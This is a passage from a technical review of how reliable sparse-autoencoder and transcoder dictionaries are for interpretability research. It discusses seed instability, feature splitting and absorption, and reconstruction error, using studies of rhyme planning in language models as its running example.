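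Some of the studies of rhyme are more exposed to this problem than others. Ma and Rui avoided it by replacing whole states. Average-difference steering moves the state along a difference that really occurs between poems, so in the example it would change only the first number. Injecting a feature is riskier, because the feature's direction may include a part that affects the output but never varies in ordinary couplets. Kim and Lee's intervention on "a" and "an" also changed a single direction. The risk there is lower, though still present, because they didn't choose the direction by searching for the largest effect on the article.

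### Checks for a proposed label

No one test covers all these errors. For a feature that supposedly represents a future word, each of the following checks catches a different mistake:

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare line breaks after the same word, with and without a rhyme still due | Taking the sound just read for a coming rhyme |
| Keep the first rhyme fixed and vary which word the model is likely to choose | Taking a rhyme family for a single word |
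| Match the subject of the texts as well as the rhyme | Taking a topic for a planned word |
| Read texts from several collections, at the activation strength found in the poem | Naming a pattern that belongs to one collection or only to the strongest activations |
| Compare the label's score with those of shuffled labels and rules that ignore the label | Crediting the label for clues in the test data |
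| Strengthen and suppress the feature, and record the words that change | Taking what activates a feature for what it promotes |
| Suppress the feature only at the early position | Calling a word "planned" when the model merely recognises it there |
| Change members of a group separately, and try closely related features | Giving a group a name that fits only some of its members |
| Compare a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole state | Creating an effect that the model doesn't normally produce |

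## How reliable the dictionaries themselves are

A feature can have an accurate label and still be partly an artefact of the dictionary, because the dictionary is a separately trained network with its own loss, size and random starting point. If Anthropic trained a second dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, it might not contain a "rabbit" feature. When researchers made this kind of comparison on open models, many features from one dictionary were missing from the other.

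### The same data with a different random seed

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one MLP of Pythia 160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in random seed. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity each time. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

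Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored high, at 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on something else. A dictionary may therefore lack an easily understood feature by chance.

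Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries, for longer training runs, and for ReLU rather than top-k dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier reports of high overlap concerned smaller ReLU dictionaries. These trends may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described its training runs as robust to the seed. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders for Qwen3 are large but use ReLU, so their size suggests lower overlap and their use of ReLU suggests higher overlap.

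A reply from June 2026 makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many had a match in almost every other dictionary, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

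The unstable features had little effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less.

The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space. A small example shows how that can happen. One dictionary might write the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another might write

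$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Both sets can rebuild any vector in the three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between features from different sets is $2/3$, so the sets have no feature in common at a threshold of 0.7. The choice of axes depends on the seed, even though the space itself is a property of the model.

Some future-word features are probably less stable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues found features for single words and groups of close synonyms among the stable ones. The unstable ones more often fired on punctuation, short fragments and strings of letters. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features. On that evidence, a feature for "accountant" is fairly likely to be stable. Qwen3's features for a vowel or a final "d" look more like the unstable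 ones. Hanna and Ameisen used a single released set of transcoders, so nobody knows whether the same sound features would appear in another set. Even if they didn't, the model could still represent the sound, with the information divided among features in a different way.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from many runs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief tuning, these reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. This is an attractive way to avoid features that depend on the random seed, but a feature for a rare rhyme might be among the first dropped. Such a feature can still matter in a couplet even if its average effect on ordinary text is small.

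### No natural size

The number of features researchers choose for a dictionary also changes what the features are. In a larger dictionary, a feature for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. Splitting would be harmless if larger and larger dictionaries approached a final list of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. The paper defines canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

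One test of completeness inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the feature overlaps with existing ones and the same information is counted twice. In GPT-2, features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, because the smaller dictionaries had missed them altogether.

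One way to test whether features can be divided is to train a second, much smaller sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. In one such test, the second autoencoder had 2,304 units for 49,152 features and used about four units per feature. The feature for "Einstein" broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

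The units explain only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so "Einstein" may include something that its units don't capture. Leask and colleagues tested two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

Large dictionaries combine features as well as splitting them, because the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer features are active. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one to describe the same square.

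The same thing could happen at a line break. The model's state after "fright" might contain the rhyme sound "-ight" and, separately, the subject of darkness. A small dictionary would show these as two features, but a large one might show a single feature that fires when both are present and promotes "night". A researcher would naturally report a planned word, although the model had stored a sound and a topic without yet combining them. An intervention would not expose the mistake, because suppressing that one feature would remove both the sound and the topic, and the line would probably stop ending in "night".

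The features found in Jacopin's two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B depend heavily on dictionary size. The search described earlier gave 98 rhyming words in the smaller dictionary. In the larger one, which has six times as many features, Jacopin reports a dedicated feature for each of 209 words. Jacopin describes the smaller dictionary as working at the level of rhyme groups and the larger at the level of words. That overstates the contrast, since "found" and "ground" already had separate features in the smaller one. Because the model was the same in both cases, we can't tell from a dictionary's level of detail whether the model plans a rhyme family or a specific word.

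### General features with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a general feature often fails to fire in particular cases where it should, because a more specific feature fires in its place. A feature for "-ight" could therefore fail to fire in some cases where the model represents that sound.

The sparsity penalty produces this effect whenever one thing implies another. "Night" always has the sound "-ight", so let the sound add $(1,0)$ to the hidden state and let the word itself add $(0,1)$. The state for "night" is then $(1,1)$. A dictionary can describe it in two ways:

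| | Features active on "night" | What the "night" feature writes | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "-ight" and "night" | $(0,1)$ | 2 |
| Absorbed | "night" only | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the state exactly, but the second has a lower loss, so training favours it. The "-ight" feature still fires on "light" and "sight", and anyone reading the texts that activate it most strongly would give it the right label without noticing that it fails to fire on some words it should.

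Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the dictionary's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

They then looked for it in real dictionaries, using the task of naming a word's first letter. A Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature for words that start with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fires instead. That feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes roughly the same amount to that direction.

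Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before switching the feature off, there was no longer a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information in the "short" feature, and the feature labelled "starts with S" played no part.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because their measure is deliberately strict and counts a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and one specific feature clearly dominates.

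Absorption could badly distort a search for planned rhymes. A researcher who checks the "-ight" feature at the newline would see it fire when the model represents only the rhyme family, but might see nothing when the model represents the specific word "night". Suppressing a "night" feature that has absorbed the "-ight" sound would also remove the sound, so the researcher could attribute a changed rhyme to the loss of the planned word when the loss of the sound caused it.

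There is independent evidence against explaining the inactive rhyme feature at Llama 3.1 8B's newline this way. Steering and patching at the newline also had little or no effect in the Llama models, and because these methods don't need a dictionary, their results make the feature's inactivity more informative.

Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity reduces absorption but doesn't remove it. A more promising remedy is a nested, or Matryoshka, dictionary, in which the first few features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest. The general "-ight" feature then has to fire on "night" too, because the first group has no separate "night" feature. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, nested dictionaries separated concepts better than standard designs but were slightly worse at reconstruction.

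### What the reconstruction leaves out

No dictionary rebuilds an activation exactly, and weak signals suffer most. Take a planned word that adds a component of strength $s$ along a direction that no other feature writes. With the usual loss, the best activation $z$ for its feature minimises $(s-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives

$$z=\max\left(0,\;s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, a "rabbit" signal of strength 5 appears as 4.5, and one of strength 0.4 disappears. The loss depends only on the signal's size, not on whether attention heads will use the signal eight tokens later.

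Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152, but doubling the size again reduced it only to 1.14. They also put each reconstruction back into the model and measured its next-token predictions, on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the original loss. The largest dictionary reached 98%, but this is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if the reconstructions made the model miss a rhyme.

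The error is also larger where a feature is missing. Leask and colleagues give the example of a feature for the phrase "make sure", which the dictionary with 1,536 features has and the one with 768 lacks:

| Dictionary | Error where "make sure" is inactive | Error where it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

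These passages are harder for both dictionaries, but the increase is twice as large for the one without the feature. The pattern was similar on average over all 657 features that the smaller dictionary lacked.

Studies of planning could easily test whether a dictionary loses information about the rhyme by subtracting its reconstruction from the hidden state at the newline and training a probe on what remains. If the probe can still predict the rhyme, the dictionary has lost at least part of that information, and the lost part's influence would pass through an error node in an attribution graph.

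Two training methods change the loss function. End-to-end training, from the 2024 paper on functionally important features, scores a dictionary on how well the model's output is preserved when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations. In principle, this rewards a feature at the newline for its effect on the end of the line. Temporal sparse autoencoders, which Bhalla and colleagues proposed in 2025, add a term that encourages high-level features to stay active from one token to the next, whereas standard training treats each position separately.

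A preference for continuity should suit a topic, or a rhyme family that the model represents throughout a line. It may suit planned words less well, because it discourages brief activity like that of Claude's "rabbit" features, which were active only at the newline.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained features with plausible automatic explanations. The usual automated interpretability scores don't separate these networks from trained ones, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

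A likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which token it received. Every occurrence of "rabbit" starts from the same embedding, so a dictionary can find a direction that is active on "rabbit" and very little else. The texts that activate this feature most would be consistent and its label would be accurate, but the feature would reflect the input rather than any learned computation.

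This undermines only part of the evidence for a future-word feature. A feature that fires on the word "rabbit" is weak evidence, because an untrained network would have one too. But an untrained network can't rhyme, so we wouldn't expect that feature to activate at a newline after "grab it", and changing the feature there couldn't produce a couplet that ends in "habit". The objection therefore doesn't apply to the interventions on Claude.

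The control would be useful when searching for features before an intervention. A dictionary for a randomised Qwen3 would probably contain many features that pass Hanna and Ameisen's five-of-ten rule. Fewer should pass their rule for rhyme sounds, because with random embeddings "ai" and "ey" have no more in common than any other two tokens. A feature that fires on both therefore probably reflects something the model has learned.

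### Comparisons with simpler methods

Dictionaries usually aren't the best tool for finding concepts that a researcher can already name, which makes doubts about whether they find the "true" features matter more. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues compared the best feature for each letter with a linear probe, and no Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested classifiers built on dictionary features in conditions that ought to favour them, such as very few training examples or wrong labels. These classifiers sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes on dictionary features,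 especially on unfamiliar data, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering as well as detection. A simple difference between average hidden states detected concepts better than dictionary features did, and prompting steered best. The steering result depends partly on how researchers choose the features, as Arad and colleagues showed with their output scores.

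*SAEBench* found that the reconstruction and sparsity scores people use to choose a dictionary did not reliably predict how useful it would be on practical tasks. Readable units can also be found without a dictionary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the model's own feed-forward layers contain them, and Hanna and Ameisen mention recent work that traces circuits through neurons alone.

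The rhyme studies are consistent with this. Maar and colleagues used average differences to redirect rhymes in all 23 of their models, with a small fraction of the compute a dictionary needs. But all these benchmarks start with a concept that somebody has chosen, so they don't measure how often a dictionary reveals something nobody thought to look for, as happened with Claude's "rabbit" features.

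### Gaps in the studies of planning

Jacopin's false matches for code and cooking in Gemma 2 2B show how a gap in a dictionary appears in practice. In programming, 80 of them were for names of data types. Nearly half of those were features for "long" that also promoted the Portuguese and Russian words for it, so they concern length, not long integers. Half of the 310 matches for control-flow keywords were features for "for" that also promoted "für" and other translations of the preposition. In cooking, "ground" was matched in the sense of "ground floor".

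Jacopin attributes the dictionary's lack of code features to the small share of code in Gemma's training text. Other work on the same model makes this doubtful. The sparse autoencoder that Rofin and colleagues studied has a feature for class and method definitions, and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma 2 2B plans in some programming tasks. A search by promoted words would miss a feature that fires on class definitions but promotes some other token. Jacopin's result therefore covers only one dictionary and one way of searching it.

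Hanna and Ameisen found a subtler gap in the features for sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Features for the answer were common when it was 1, less common when it was 2 or 3, and rarer still for higher numbers. They say it is unclear whether the model has special representations for small numbers or the transcoder misses the features for large ones. They also suggest that the model may need the number in advance only when that number calls for the unusual verb "is".

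The models' correct arithmetic doesn't show whether the gap is in the model or the transcoder, because the models could have worked out the number after reading "are". If a probe at "there" could read 6 as easily as 1, the model would already represent both numbers at that point, and the gap would be in the transcoder. If the probe could read only 1, the gap would more likely be in the model.

Few planning features were active on Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish prompts, which raises the same problem. They suspect that Qwen3's Spanish is too weak. Yet the larger models wrote "la" for up to 60% of the nouns that need it while usually getting "el" right, so something distinguished the two cases. It may have been a plan that the transcoder failed to capture, or the description itself, since a sentence that begins "El animal marino" has already used the masculine article.

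A researcher can also find features that aren't there, as with the activations that Jacopin's code read from the wrong side of the MLP. If $m$ is the state before the MLP and $e$ is the direction that a feature reads, the code computed

$$e\cdot\big(m+\mathrm{MLP}(m)\big)=e\cdot m+e\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(m)$$

when it should have computed only $e\cdot m$. With a threshold of 0.5, a true reading of 0.2 means that the feature is silent. If the extra term is 0.6, the code reports an activation of 0.8.

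Jacopin had checked the implementation against *circuit-tracer*, and all 90 compared features matched almost perfectly. But that check couldn't detect an analysis that fed a correct encoder the wrong vector. A reconstruction test settled the question, because a transcoder given the right input should reproduce the MLP's output. Anyone using a downloaded dictionary can run that test in a few minutes. Jacopin states that none of the paper's causal results depend on the faulty readings.

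### Why a missing feature is weak evidence

The share of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features, about half, is the product of two unknown numbers, how often Claude plans and how often the dictionary and the search reveal a plan that exists:

$$0.5=1.0\times0.5=0.7\times0.71=0.5\times1.0$$

The count of features can't show which of these products is the true one.

By the same reasoning, finding a feature is stronger evidence for a plan than failing to find one is against it. If a search detects 50% of real plans and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without one, and the probability of a plan beforehand is 50%, a positive result raises that probability to 91%. A negative result lowers it only to 34%, because the search misses half of all real plans.

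If the search revealed 95% of real plans, a negative result would bring the probability down to 5%. Researchers who want to argue that a model doesn't plan therefore have to measure how sensitive their search is. They could take a model whose rhymes respond to the "night" direction, add that direction to the newline state at several strengths, and record the weakest strength that still shows up in the dictionary's features. Without that measurement, better evidence against a plan comes from methods that don't depend on a dictionary, such as replacing the whole newline state and finding that the rhyme stays the same.
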